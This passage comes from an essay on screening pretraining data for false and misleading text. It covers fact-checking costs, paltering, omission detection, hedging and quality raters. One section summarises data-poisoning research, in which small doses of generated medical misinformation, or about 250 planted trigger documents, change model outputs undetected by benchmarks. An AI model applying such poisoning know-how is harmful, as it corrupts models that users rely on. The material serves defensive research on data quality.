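The biographies contained about one fact for every four words. Most web text is probably less dense, so this estimate assumes one claim for every ten words, or 50 claims in an average document of 500 words. It also assumes that 1,000 searches cost $1. The average length and the price are round numbers for illustration, and the totals change in proportion to them.

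| What is checked | Documents | Claims per document | Searches per claim | Total searches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 6.5 billion | 50 | 1 | 325 billion | $325 million |
| Every claim, more thoroughly | 6.5 billion | 50 | 3 | 975 billion | $975 million |
| Check-worthy claims only | 6.5 billion | 8 | 1 | 52 billion | $52 million |
| Every claim in a sample | 100,000 | 50 | 1 | 5 million | $5,000 |

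The third row assumes that 16 per cent of claims are check-worthy, the share of debate sentences that at least one of the nine outlets chose. At 1,000 searches a second, the searches in the first row would take about ten years.

A developer could avoid search fees by storing a reference collection locally, as Min and colleagues did with Wikipedia, though this would cover fewer claims. A model would still have to judge each claim. If each judgement took as long as the fastest set-up for propella-1 takes to label a document, 325 billion judgements would take about 3.3 million GPU hours, compared with the 6,000 GPU hours the FineWeb-Edu classifier needed to score its whole corpus.

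### Cheaper substitutes

The option that takes the least compute is a small classifier that reads only the document. The MultiCW results suggest that it can learn to recognise claims worth checking, but a claim's wording usually doesn't show whether it is true. For example, without other information about a town, the classifier can't tell whether "Shop takings fell 12 per cent" or "Shop takings rose 12 per cent" is correct.

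Such classifiers can still appear to detect falsehood. Chrysidis and colleagues trained one that sorted full articles into credible, unreliable and fact-checking material with 89 per cent accuracy. However, the first two labels came from the outlet's reputation, so the classifier may have learned how unreliable outlets write rather than which of their articles are false. It would probably label a false report as credible if it were written in the style of a news agency.

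A large model can draw on what it remembers, without a search. Min and colleagues tested this by asking ChatGPT whether each fact was true, first without any evidence and then with passages from Wikipedia:

| Writer of the biographies | Facts supported, according to people | ChatGPT without evidence | ChatGPT with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
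| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT checked statements without being given evidence, it labelled far too many false ones as true and ranked the most accurate writer last. Current models contain much more factual information and would probably judge statements about famous people more accurately. They are less likely to contain information about one town's shops, and a model that has learned a popular falsehood may label it as true.

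Sampling is more promising, because an average can be accurate even when some individual verdicts are wrong. If a developer checks 1,000 randomly chosen claims from a collection and finds that 5 per cent are false, the true rate is probably between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, provided the checker's errors are small or cancel out. Doing this for each collection would show which parts of a corpus need closer attention. But it would not identify the false claims outside the sample, so the developer would have to keep, drop or down-weight a whole collection based on its average.

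### How much false text it takes to affect a model

Whether this expense is justified depends partly on how much harm false claims do during training. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with The Pile, a widely used training corpus. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 medical topics and had GPT-3.5 write convincing articles that contradicted accepted medicine. They then trained models on versions of the corpus that included these articles.

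According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the researchers' main experiments used models with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained these on 31.4 billion tokens, of which false articles made up 0.5 or 1 per cent. They then had each model complete phrases such as the name of a drug followed by "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. The models trained on false articles produced more harmful content about the chosen topics and, TechSpot reports, about other medical subjects.

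Alber and colleagues then reduced the amount. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001 per cent) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. The 2,000 articles they used cost $5 to generate. The affected models did as well as the others on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

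The headline on Tangermann's article describes "the whole thing" as compromised, which goes too far. TechSpot reports that just over 7 per cent of answers contained incorrect information at the smallest dose, so most did not. The figure of 0.001 per cent also makes the dose sound smaller than it was for the topic concerned. The 60 topics in the main experiments appeared in about 4.5 per cent of The Pile's documents, or roughly 0.075 per cent per topic. If vaccines were about as common, the false articles would have made up around 1 per cent of the text on vaccines. The models were also small, and the false articles were all slanted the same way, unlike the scattered mistakes in ordinary web text.

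The experiment shows that false text can make a model less accurate, but not that the model becomes dishonest. A model that repeats a false claim about vaccines may have learned the claim as fact.

Alber and colleagues also classed seven of The Pile's 22 components, including Common Crawl and GitHub, as vulnerable to planted misinformation. They classed the other 15 as stable because editors, reviewers or others moderate them. These labels apply to whole collections and don't measure the accuracy of each document. Project Gutenberg's old books, for example, count as stable because nobody can now alter them, but their medical advice may be a century out of date. The FineWeb-Edu score applies to individual documents, but it measures educational value, so a clear lesson in a discredited theory could score well.

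Alber and colleagues propose screening what the model writes. GPT-4 extracts medical relationships from a passage, such as a drug and the disease it treats, and a program flags any that are missing from a database of 416,302 accepted relationships. This caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages with an F1 of 85.7 per cent, which implies that about one flag in five was wrong. A developer could apply the same check to medical documents before training, but the result would depend heavily on the database. A second database that Alber and colleagues tried contained only about 11 per cent of the relationships known to be sound. Most subjects outside medicine have no comparable database.

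A filter for training text would also have to miss very little. If false vaccine articles made up 0.01 per cent of a corpus and a filter caught 90 per cent of them, the rest would make up 0.001 per cent, the dose that still had an effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a* (2025) suggests that the number of documents can matter more than their share. In its experiments, about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest models had trained on 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. False claims may behave differently, because a false claim about vaccines competes with many accurate ones, whereas nothing in the clean text contradicted the planted response. A filter that removed accurate articles by mistake would weaken that competition.

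## True statements that mislead

The traders' brief about the bus lane would pass a fact-check, but it would probably persuade councillors that the lane had cost the shops money, contrary to the evidence from other towns. To label such a text, an annotator has to judge what readers will conclude as well as what the writer states.

### What a text implies

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than they say. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be truthful, informative and relevant, and they interpret the words accordingly. In Grice's best-known example, a professor's reference for a philosophy student praises only the student's English and attendance. Readers assume the professor would have mentioned any talent for philosophy, so they conclude the student has none. Grice called such unstated meanings implicatures.

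Readers of the newspaper column likewise connect the fall in takings with the bus lane because they expect the sentence about takings to be relevant to the complaint just before it. The same words would imply nothing about bus lanes in a council table of monthly takings. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warns that splitting a text into separate claims can keep each claim true but lose what the text implied.

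The philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguishes lying, which is saying something false, from merely misleading, which is saying something true and letting the listener infer a falsehood. She doesn't think misleading is generally less wrong than lying. In one of her examples, a man cooks with peanut oil to kill a guest who has a peanut allergy. When she asks about peanuts, he truthfully replies that he put none in the meal, and a lie would hardly have been worse. If Saul is right, a developer who removes dishonest documents has no obvious reason to be more lenient with misleading documents that contain only true statements.

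### Paltering, cherry-picking, missing context and framing

In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) identify three elements of a full lie: the speaker intends to deceive, the words are literally false, and the listener comes to believe something untrue. Paltering has the same intention and effect, but the words are not literally false. For example, Zeckhauser, a tournament bridge player, could say he reached the finals of the World Pairs Championship without mentioning that a tenth of the pairs did.

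Related terms differ mainly in whether they say anything about the writer's intentions:

| Term | Meaning | Intent to mislead? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Stating something one believes to be false | Required | "Takings fell 30 per cent." |
| Paltering | Misleading someone by means of true statements | Required | Blaming the lane for the 12 per cent fall while knowing that other towns had the same fall |
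| Cherry-picking | Reporting only the evidence that favours one's conclusion | Not required | Looking at six months of figures and reporting only March |
| Missing context | Leaving out a fact that readers need to avoid a wrong conclusion | Not required | Never checking the other towns |
| Misleading framing | Using wording, order or emphasis to suggest more than the facts support | Not required | Mentioning the other towns only in the last paragraph, under the headline "Takings plunge after bus lane opens" |
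| Honest selection | Leaving out facts that would not change the conclusion | Absent | Not giving the length of the lane |

One text can fit several rows, since cherry-picking is a common way to palter. A misleading text can also support a true conclusion. If the lane really had damaged trade, a columnist who reported only the worst month would exaggerate the damage but would be right that the lane caused it.

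Every text leaves something out, so an omission alone doesn't show that a text is misleading. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, offers a more useful standard by defining misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants. In Yi's main example, a post gives accurate figures for US poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden. It encourages readers to credit one and blame the other, but leaves out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that affected the figures.

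An annotator can apply this standard by adding the missing fact and asking whether a sensible reader would still reach the same conclusion. Adding the length of the bus lane would not affect the conclusion, but adding the figures for other towns would. The test is harder to apply when readers differ, since a retail analyst would immediately ask about other towns and many newspaper readers would not.

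### Experiments on paltering in negotiations

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) tested the effectiveness of paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, and how people judge it. In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial than for residential development. The owners knew that the buyer's firm built homes, and the researchers told them to ask whether the buyer planned to develop the land commercially, which every buyer did.

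Some buyers admitted that they did not plan to build homes, and others falsely said that they did. The rest paltered, giving true but misleading answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." The owners then wrote down the lowest price they would accept. Later, they learned the truth and rated the buyer's honesty.

| Buyer's answer | Owners who expected commercial use | Average lowest price | Honesty rating, from 1 to 7 |
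|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

Paltering misled the owners almost as effectively as lying, and the differences between the last two rows were not statistically significant. But with only 80 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

People also seem more willing to palter than to lie. In an online experiment, 550 participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. One group could tell the truth or lie. The other could tell the truth or palter, with a true but evasive remark about how well the car had started in the cold. In the first group 55 per cent lied, and in the second 71 per cent paltered, even though the lie offered an 80 per cent chance of a $1 bonus and the palter only 60 per cent.

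Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives experienced in negotiation. Of these, 52 per cent said they paltered, or misled with true statements, in at least some of their negotiations, compared with 21 per cent who said they lied. The survey warrants some caution because other researchers have questioned data in several papers by one of its authors, Francesca Gino, who denies wrongdoing. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the data, lists the survey as the only part of the paper for which three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data; the fourth doesn't know.

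Annotators can sometimes recognise paltering very consistently. In a further experiment, 98 pairs negotiated by online chat, and two research assistants sorted the buyers' answers into categories such as truth, lie and palter. On the 50 transcripts that both rated, their reliability was 0.99 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that does not correct for chance. However, they knew the buyers' situation in advance, and only one hidden fact mattered. An annotator reading a web page does not know what the writer believed or which missing fact to look for.

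### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Paltering experiments involve one listener at a time. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) studied a whole population. They estimated how much false stories contributed to low uptake of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, compared with stories that fact-checkers had not flagged.

The estimate combined how much a story changes the intentions of people who see it with how many people see it. Experiments with 18,725 participants in total provided evidence about the effect on intentions. According to VaccineNation, a story's persuasive effect depended most on how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk. The researchers then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate the effects of 13,206 links about vaccines, far more than they could test directly,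 and accounted for how widely each had circulated.

Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that unflagged content encouraging vaccine scepticism had 46 times the impact of flagged misinformation. Flagged stories did more harm each time someone saw one, but far fewer people saw them. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious-disease centre, gives the example of a *Chicago Tribune* story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". More than 50 million Facebook users saw it, over six times the views of all the flagged content combined.

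A less persuasive story can have a larger total effect if more people see it. In a hypothetical case where a false story lowers vaccination intentions by 1 percentage point among a million viewers, and a true one lowers them by 0.3 points among 50 million, the true story has 15 times the total effect.

The study does not show that all the unflagged stories were misleading. It grouped them by their effect on readers, and an accurate, balanced report of a rare side effect could also make some people hesitate. The *Tribune* headline also mentioned that health officials were investigating the cause. Readers could still infer that the vaccine had killed the doctor, but a newspaper has good reason to report such an investigation. The estimate also concerns what people intended to do, and for most of the links it relies on predicted effects.

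The factor of 46 also does not apply to pretraining, because it depends on how many Facebook users saw each story. A language model may train on a hugely popular article about as often as on an obscure one, especially if the developer has removed near-duplicates. But a filter based on fact-checkers' flags would still have left the *Tribune* story in the corpus.

### How outside facts change the verdict on one sentence

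An annotator can label a word such as "reckless" as loaded language from the page alone. But whether the sentence "Shop takings fell 12 per cent in March" is misleading depends on facts from elsewhere. In the table, a hypothetical annotator discovers these facts one at a time. All but the last are compatible with what the example has assumed so far, and the last is a new assumption.

| What the annotator learns | Verdict on the sentence in the column |
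|---|---|
| The council's records show a 12 per cent fall. | True, but its implication is untested. |
| The figure compares March with the previous March. | The usual seasonal pattern cannot explain the fall. If the comparison were with February, it might. |
| The bus lane opened on 1 March. | The lane could have affected the whole month. If it had opened on 25 March, it could hardly explain the fall. |
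| Takings fell by 12 per cent in similar towns without bus lanes. | Misleading, because something other than the lane probably caused the fall. |
| Takings recovered in April, with the lane still open. | More clearly misleading, if the column appeared after the April figures. |
| Floods closed many shops in the other towns in March, but not here. | Uncertain again, because the other towns are no longer a fair comparison. |

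The comparison with other towns matters most. A rough estimate of the lane's effect is the change in takings in this town minus the change in similar towns. Takings fell by 12 per cent in both, so the estimate is −12 − (−12) = 0 percentage points. If takings elsewhere had fallen by only 2 per cent, the estimate would be −12 − (−2) = −10 percentage points, and the columnist's sentence would be fair evidence against the lane. But if the floods caused 8 points of the 12 per cent fall elsewhere, the other towns would have lost only 4 per cent without them, and the estimate would be −12 − (−4) = −8 percentage points.

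An annotator who stopped after the third fact would pass the sentence, one who stopped after the fifth would flag it, and one who found the report of the floods would hesitate. More research can reverse the verdict or make it less certain, and nothing in the column shows when to stop. Two careful annotators could therefore disagree because they found different facts, even if they agreed on what "misleading" means.

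To decide whether the columnist paltered, we would need to know where the 12 per cent figure came from. If it came from a council table that listed all the towns side by side, the columnist almost certainly saw the other figures and chose not to mention them, but if a shopkeeper mentioned it in conversation, the columnist may never have known about the others. "Missing context" is therefore a safer label for documents than "paltering", because applying it doesn't require a judgement about what the writer knew or intended.

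### Attempts to find omitted facts automatically

Fact-checkers have labelled incomplete claims for years. According to *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates a statement "Half True" if it is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context. That paper's PolitiFact dataset contains 3,591 such claims. The label is broader than paltering, since part of the statement can be wrong and the speaker may have made an honest mistake. *Beware of deception* (2023), an early attempt to detect half-truths automatically, defined them more narrowly as partly true statements that intentionally omit important details.

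*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 15,000 political claims from PolitiFact and a method called TRACER, which adds a second stage to ordinary fact-checking. TRACER matches the claim with the evidence, infers what the speaker wants the audience to conclude, and estimates how much the unmentioned evidence would affect that conclusion. For the column, it would have to infer the conclusion "the bus lane caused the fall" and then detect that the figures for other towns undermine that conclusion. TRACER raised the F1 score for half-true claims by 16 points in the system it improved most, but the improvement depends on having the relevant evidence available.

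Yi tested what models can do without that evidence. The dataset contains 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated. GPT-5.6 Sol organised the evidence from the fact-checkers' articles, and people checked the evidence and the labels. Among messages with an identified fault, the main fault was omission or selective presentation in 17.6 per cent and fabrication in 16.1 per cent. The tested models received only the claim, its speaker, date and setting, and a short description of the context.

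| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Described readers' likely interpretation correctly | 91% | 97% |
| F1 for identifying omission as the main fault | 0.276 | 0.463 |
| F1 for recognising messages that do not mislead | 0.179 | 0.393 |

Both models could usually predict what readers would conclude, but they were much worse at recognising that the problem was an omission. The last row is a particular concern for filtering, although its figures are rough because only 63 of the messages were not misleading.

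Comparing several reports of the same event is another way to find what one of them left out. The system in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) links an article to other news coverage and has a language model suggest why the writer might have omitted particular information. It uses these suggestions to decide whether the article is misinformation. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) goes further and writes out the missing fact, which a person could then check.

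When a language model sorted the omissions that *Reasoning About the Unsaid* found, misinformation left out comparisons and dissenting voices more often than real news did. The column about the bus lane leaves out such a comparison. But both systems need other coverage of the same event, and few outlets report on a single high street. If every outlet overlooked the same fact, comparing them would not reveal the omission. An exclusive story could also make all the other articles look incomplete.

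*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares a news preview, such as a headline and picture, with the full article, so it doesn't need to search for other coverage. This can catch a headline that misleads by leaving out what the article explains, but it can't detect the omission if the article leaves out the same fact.

Arguments that misrepresent science can also be compared with their source, because the writer usually cites a study. *Missci* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs 184 such arguments from articles by HealthFeedback, a fact-checking site that works with scientists. In one, a claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 relies on a study in which chloroquine reduced coronavirus infection. But the study used cell cultures rather than patients, and a different coronavirus. The claim therefore depends on two unstated and faulty assumptions: that what works in cells works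 in people, and that the two viruses respond alike.

The 184 arguments contained 435 such gaps. When at least two annotators found the same gap, they agreed moderately on the type of fallacy, with an alpha of 0.52. On average, a single annotator found 72.5 per cent of the gaps in the final version, even with the fact-checkers' explanation. The most common fallacy was the "fallacy of exclusion", which means ignoring relevant information.

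Glockner and colleagues gave models the claim, the accurate finding and the overlooked detail, and asked them to state the faulty step and name its type. GPT-4's first answer named an accepted type for 31.7 per cent of the gaps in reasoning, against 13.1 per cent for random guessing. Its accuracy rose to as much as 77.1 per cent when the researchers supplied the faulty step, so most of the difficulty was in working out the missing reasoning. Newer models would probably do better. The dataset includes no accurate claims, so it cannot show how often a program would find fault with honest reporting. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) extends the work by linking the faults to passages in the studies themselves, which a program working without a fact-checker would have to find.

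The datasets of Tang, Yi and Glockner all began with claims that fact-checkers had already investigated. A developer labelling a web corpus would have to find the missing facts in documents that nobody has examined, which is more open-ended than checking the facts a document states.

### Whether filters favour polished deception

Suppose a developer filters a corpus with labels for loaded language, fallacies and false claims, but not for missing context. The filter might remove the newspaper column but would keep the traders' brief. In an invented example on a larger scale, a corpus contains 9,000 crude misleading documents and 1,000 polished ones, and the filter removes 80 per cent of the crude ones and 5 per cent of the polished ones.

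| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Crude misleading documents | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| Polished misleading documents | 1,000 | 950 |
| Polished share | 10% | 35% |

Critics of such a filter can point to the last row. Most of the remaining deceptive writing would still be crude in this example, but a larger share of it would look careful and cite sources. Readers may also find such writing harder to recognise. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that palters are harder to detect and punish than lies, and therefore probably more common and more harmful in total, though they offer this as a conjecture. If people who want to influence language models learned how the filters worked, they would have a reason to replace false claims with selective true ones.

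Campaign advertisements can mislead by telling half-truths. Adair (2012) reports in *Half-truths fill the air* that PolitiFact's national team rated 32 per cent of the advertisements it checked Half True, compared with 22 per cent of all the statements it checked. It rated 18 per cent of the advertisements False or Pants on Fire, its two lowest ratings, compared with 29 per cent of all statements. Campaigns may prefer half-truths because opponents and journalists examine their advertisements closely, but the difference could also partly reflect which statements PolitiFact chose to check.

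However, the filter in the example still reduces the number of misleading documents from 10,000 to 2,750. If crude text is much more common than polished text, removing it could be worthwhile even though the polished text stays. Yi's data give this some support, since 58.3 per cent of messages with a misleading fault were highly emotional and only 13.7 per cent were calm. The Facebook study found that flagged misinformation was also more persuasive per view, which may be the more relevant comparison for a model trained on each document about once.

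Neither finding establishes how common polished deception is on the web. Fact-checkers tend to investigate claims that have attracted attention, so omissions in calmly written trade briefs and company reports are probably under-represented in Yi's data. A developer could get a better estimate by giving specialists enough time to research a random sample of calm, well-sourced documents and look for what each one left out.

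## Citing evidence, stating uncertainty and treating opponents fairly

All the labels so far mark faults. A developer could also look for merits and give more weight to documents in which the writer argues well. An annotator can observe at least three such merits:

1. **Checkable evidence.** The writer gives sources, data or reasoning that a reader could examine.
2. **Matched confidence.** The writer sounds as sure as the evidence allows, neither more nor less.
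3. **Fairness to opponents.** The writer describes opposing views in terms that the people who hold them would accept.

Citing evidence, stating uncertainty and treating opponents fairly are features of a text, whereas honesty depends on what the writer believes. A sincere believer in a quack remedy may cite nothing and sound certain. A lobbyist who knows that a product is harmful can supply footnotes, caveats and a polite account of the other side. These features are therefore evidence of honesty, not proof of it. They still help readers whatever the writer's motives, since a reader with the source can catch an error, even a deliberate one.

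### Evidence that readers can check

Wikipedia's verifiability policy tells editors to back up claims with reliable sources, and editors can mark an unsourced claim "citation needed". Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Citation Needed*, studied how editors decide what needs a citation. They worked through the guidelines of the English, French and Italian editions and asked 36 editors why particular sentences did or did not need a source. From this they listed eight reasons for citing and five for not citing. For example, statistics, quotations, scientific claims and surprising claims need a source, but common knowledge does not, nor does a novel's plot in an article about that novel.

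Under these rules, the columnist's sentence about shop takings needs a source because it contains a statistic, and the sentence about economists needs one because it reports other people's opinions.

Redi and colleagues also built a classifier using 20,000 sentences from Wikipedia's best articles, half of them with a citation. It predicted which sentences had one with an F1 of 0.904, compared with 0.766 for individual editors, who asked for too many citations. The comparison favours the classifier, because both were scored against the articles' existing citations and the classifier had trained on similar sentences. On sentences from political debates, it tended to label everything as not needing a citation, because debates read differently from an encyclopedia. It could fail on opinion columns for the same reason.

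A label for needing a citation also doesn't show whether a citation is useful. *Measuring Verifiability in Online Information* (2015) distinguishes technical from practical verifiability and suggests a browser extension that would score the references on any web page for both. A reference can be complete and correctly formatted but lead to a book that few readers can obtain, and even a source that everyone can open may not support the claim.

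### Hedges and matched confidence

Writers express doubt with hedges, such as "may", "suggests" and "probably". For *The BioScope corpus* (2008), Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues had annotators mark hedges and the words they apply to in more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. About 13 per cent of sentences in the radiology reports and 19 per cent in the full papers contained a hedge.

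A list of hedging words is not enough to find hedges, because the same word can express uncertainty in one sentence and not in another. "Appear" is a hedge in "the treatment appears to work", but not in a sentence about when larvae appear. In the radiology reports, 98 per cent of the uses of "or" expressed uncertainty, often between two possible diagnoses, compared with 9 per cent in the abstracts.

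*The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition in detecting uncertain sentences. The programs looked for hedges in biology papers and weasel words in Wikipedia. Weasel words, such as "some people claim", make a vague or evasive statement sound as if it says something important. The best F1 was 86.4 out of 100 for biology and 60.2 for Wikipedia.

The organisers' lists of typical hedges and typical weasel words both include "may", "suggest" and "probable". A biologist who writes that a protein "may" cause a disease is usually being careful, while an encyclopedia editor who uses the same word without a source might be avoiding the question.

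Neither dataset records whether the doubt is justified. To label matched confidence, an annotator has to estimate the strength of the evidence and compare it with how sure the writer sounds. Changing "is strangling our high street" to "may be strangling our high street" adds a hedge to the column, but the claim is still too strong if takings fell just as much in towns without a bus lane.

### Neutral wording and opposing views

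Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy tells editors to represent all significant published views "fairly, proportionately, and as far as possible without bias". For *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky collected edits that cited this policy and examined 100 of them.

In 57, the editor had changed one-sided or emphatic wording, for example by replacing "McMansions" with "homes". Recasens and colleagues call this framing bias. In the other 43, the editor had changed how true a claim sounded, for example by replacing "claimed" with "stated". They call this epistemological bias. "Revealed" makes a disputed finding sound established, while a hedge can cast doubt on something that everyone accepts.

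These edits provide examples of neutral wording, which is only part of fairness. The traders' brief about the bus lane is worded neutrally but never mentions why anyone supports the scheme.

Research on argument quality comes closer. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) provides ratings of 320 arguments on 15 dimensions of logic, rhetoric and reasonableness. One dimension, global sufficiency, concerns how well an argument deals with both sides of the issue. Another is success in emotional appeal, so a passage could score higher for the same feature that a propaganda annotator would mark.

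No dimension measures whether opponents would recognise their own view in the text's description of it. A project could give each text to an annotator who holds the opposing view and could judge this directly. That would be practical for well-known controversies, but harder for a local dispute about a bus lane.

### Agreement on the labels for merits

The projects measured agreement in different ways:

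| Task | Project | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Choose why a sentence needs a citation, from eight reasons | Redi and colleagues | 63%, against 12.5% by chance |
| Mark the hedging words | Vincze and colleagues | F1 of 84.0 in radiology reports, 79.1 in abstracts and 77.6 in full papers |
| Mark all the words a hedge applies to | Vincze and colleagues | F1 of 81.9, 76.7 and 62.5 |
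| Find the word that makes a sentence biased | Recasens and colleagues | 40.7%, against 5.1% by chance |
| Rate the quality of an argument | Wachsmuth and colleagues | Alpha from 0.26 (emotional appeal) to 0.51 (overall quality) |

The two percentages give a kappa of 0.58 for citation reasons and 0.38 for biased words. The 0.58 is probably too high, because the workers chose a few reasons much more often than the rest and so would have agreed by chance more than the assumed 12.5 per cent of the time.

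The workers found it hard to pick out the biased word, even though they knew that each sentence contained one. Ten workers read each sentence, and in 37 per cent of cases their most popular choice matched the word that the Wikipedia editor had changed. Some workers told the researchers that the biases seemed very slight, if they existed at all.

Annotators seem to agree more when they look for particular words than when they judge fairness or quality. Training may explain part of the difference, since linguists with written guidelines marked the hedges, while untrained online workers looked for the biased words.

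### Quality raters for pretraining data

Developers already score pretraining documents for merits, though mostly for ones other than citing evidence, stating uncertainty and treating opponents fairly. In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) used a large model, Llama 3.3, to rate web documents for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness, and trained a small model to reproduce each rating. The table compares these scores, and the educational value score from FineWeb-Edu, with the three merits.

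| Score | What earns a high rating | Overlap with the merits |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | Content that only experts can follow | None |
| Readability | Clear and coherent sentences | None |
| Reasoning | Several linked steps, analysis and comparison of viewpoints | Some, with evidence and fairness |
| Cleanliness | Complete sentences without stray links or advertisements | None, and it may count against reference lists |
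| Educational value | Usefulness for teaching | Little, since a clear lesson can be one-sided |

None of the five covers whether a text's confidence matches its evidence. Reasoning comes closest to assessing whether a text argues on the merits, but Zhuang and colleagues' examples raise doubts about it. A favourable review of a jazz album received 5, the top score, and an announcement of a concert hall's first shows received 3. The small models reached F1 scores of 87 to 92 per cent, but these scores measure agreement with Llama's ratings, so the models presumably learned such mistakes too.

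Zhuang and colleagues combined these ratings with others to make 25 scores and looked for the best weight for each. They chose random weights, selected the documents with the highest weighted totals, trained a tiny model on them and measured how well it predicted other text. They repeated this 256 times, then fitted a program to estimate the prediction error for any set of weights and used it to find the weights with the lowest estimated error.

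Equal weights would have been 4 per cent each. The highest weight, 5.64 per cent, went to the educational value score from an earlier project called QuRating. The FineWeb-Edu score, which also measures educational value, received 4.93 per cent, the reasoning score 4.44 per cent and QuRating's writing style score 0.05 per cent. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the selected documents averaged 47.0 per cent on a set of standard tests, compared with 43.8 per cent for one trained on randomly chosen documents.

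The selection therefore improved the model, but the procedure rewards honest text only when it also reduces prediction error. A developer could add scores for the three merits to the existing 25, but the procedure might give them almost no weight, so their weights would have to come from a test of honesty instead.

### Footnotes, proofs, novels and false balance

Suppose a program scores documents by counting citations, hedges and mentions of opposing views. Four kinds of document show where the counts go wrong.

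| Document | Result of counting | Judgement of a careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| A fringe medical article with forty footnotes | High for evidence | Depends on whether the sources are sound and support the claims |
| A correct mathematical proof with no hedges or citations | Low for everything | Excellent for evidence and confidence, because readers can check every step |
| A novel | Low for everything | The merits do not apply |
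| An article that gives equal space to the finding that smoking causes lung cancer and to people who deny it | High for fairness | Poor for confidence, because it makes a settled question look open |

A label for merits needs a "not applicable" option for texts like the proof and the novel. Without one, a developer who favoured documents with high scores would lose fiction, recipes and much of mathematics along with the bad arguments.

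The article on smoking is harder to label because its writer may describe the deniers in terms they would accept, which is the third merit. But giving the deniers equal space implies that they have roughly equal support. Wikipedia's policy addresses this by requiring articles to represent views "proportionately", so an article can describe a minority view accurately and also report how few researchers hold it. To apply that rule, annotators need to know the state of the evidence, and in a newer dispute they may disagree about whether the question is settled.

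### An honest argument against the bus lane

A writer can show all three merits and still argue forcefully for one side. Here is an honest version of the column, with some further invented facts:

> The council should scrap its reckless bus lane, which is a waste of money. According to the council's own monitoring report, the lane cost £600,000 and saves the average passenger 40 seconds. Supporters say that people need time to change their habits, and that those who cannot afford a car deserve a reliable bus. They do deserve one, but the bus company says the same money would have paid for three years of Sunday services, which would probably help them far more. We shouldn't blame the lane for the 12 per cent fall in shop takings in March, because other towns had the same fall and ours recovered in April.

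Readers can look up the cost and the time saved in the council's report, and can ask the bus company about the Sunday services. The columnist is certain about the cost, says "probably" about the benefit of the alternative, and drops the claim about takings because the evidence is against it. Supporters of the lane would probably accept the column's account of their reasons, though they would dislike its conclusion.

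The column is still advocacy, because its writer demands that the council scrap the lane. An annotator would still mark "reckless" as loaded language, so a filter that removed every document with a technique label would remove both this version and the original.

The merits also depend on facts outside the text. If the columnist had invented the 40 seconds, the paragraph would look the same, and only someone who opened the council's report would find out.

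### Imitating an honest style

A dishonest writer could also give the original column an academic manner:

> Some evidence suggests that the bus lane may be harming the high street. Shop takings fell 12 per cent in March (council figures, table 4). Supporters of the scheme dispute this, and more research is needed.

This version has a source, several hedges and a mention of the other side. But it leaves out the other towns and the recovery in April, and it doesn't explain why supporters disagree. A program that counts surface features could still rate it above the honest column, which is blunter and contains the word "reckless".

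Some scores already favour an encyclopedic style. One of the 25 scores in *Meta-rater* measures how closely a document's words and word pairs resemble those of Wikipedia. Its weight is 4.69 per cent, which is higher than the weight for reasoning. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewording pages in the style of Wikipedia can change the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision.

Honest people who write in other styles would lose out. A shopkeeper who posts "my takings were down in March but fine again by April, so I don't think it's the buses" gives first-hand evidence and a reasonable conclusion, without a footnote or a technical term. Comparing forum posts only with other forum posts would reduce this problem, but a polished post would still have an advantage over a plain one.

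Checking a few sources protects better against imitation than counting them. If 20 of the 40 footnotes in the fringe article do not support its claims, a checker who opens three at random has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that doesn't. This takes far less work than verifying every claim, though the checker still needs access to the sources. Spot checks would not catch a writer who cites selectively, because each source would support the sentence it accompanies.

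## Credibility ratings of news sources

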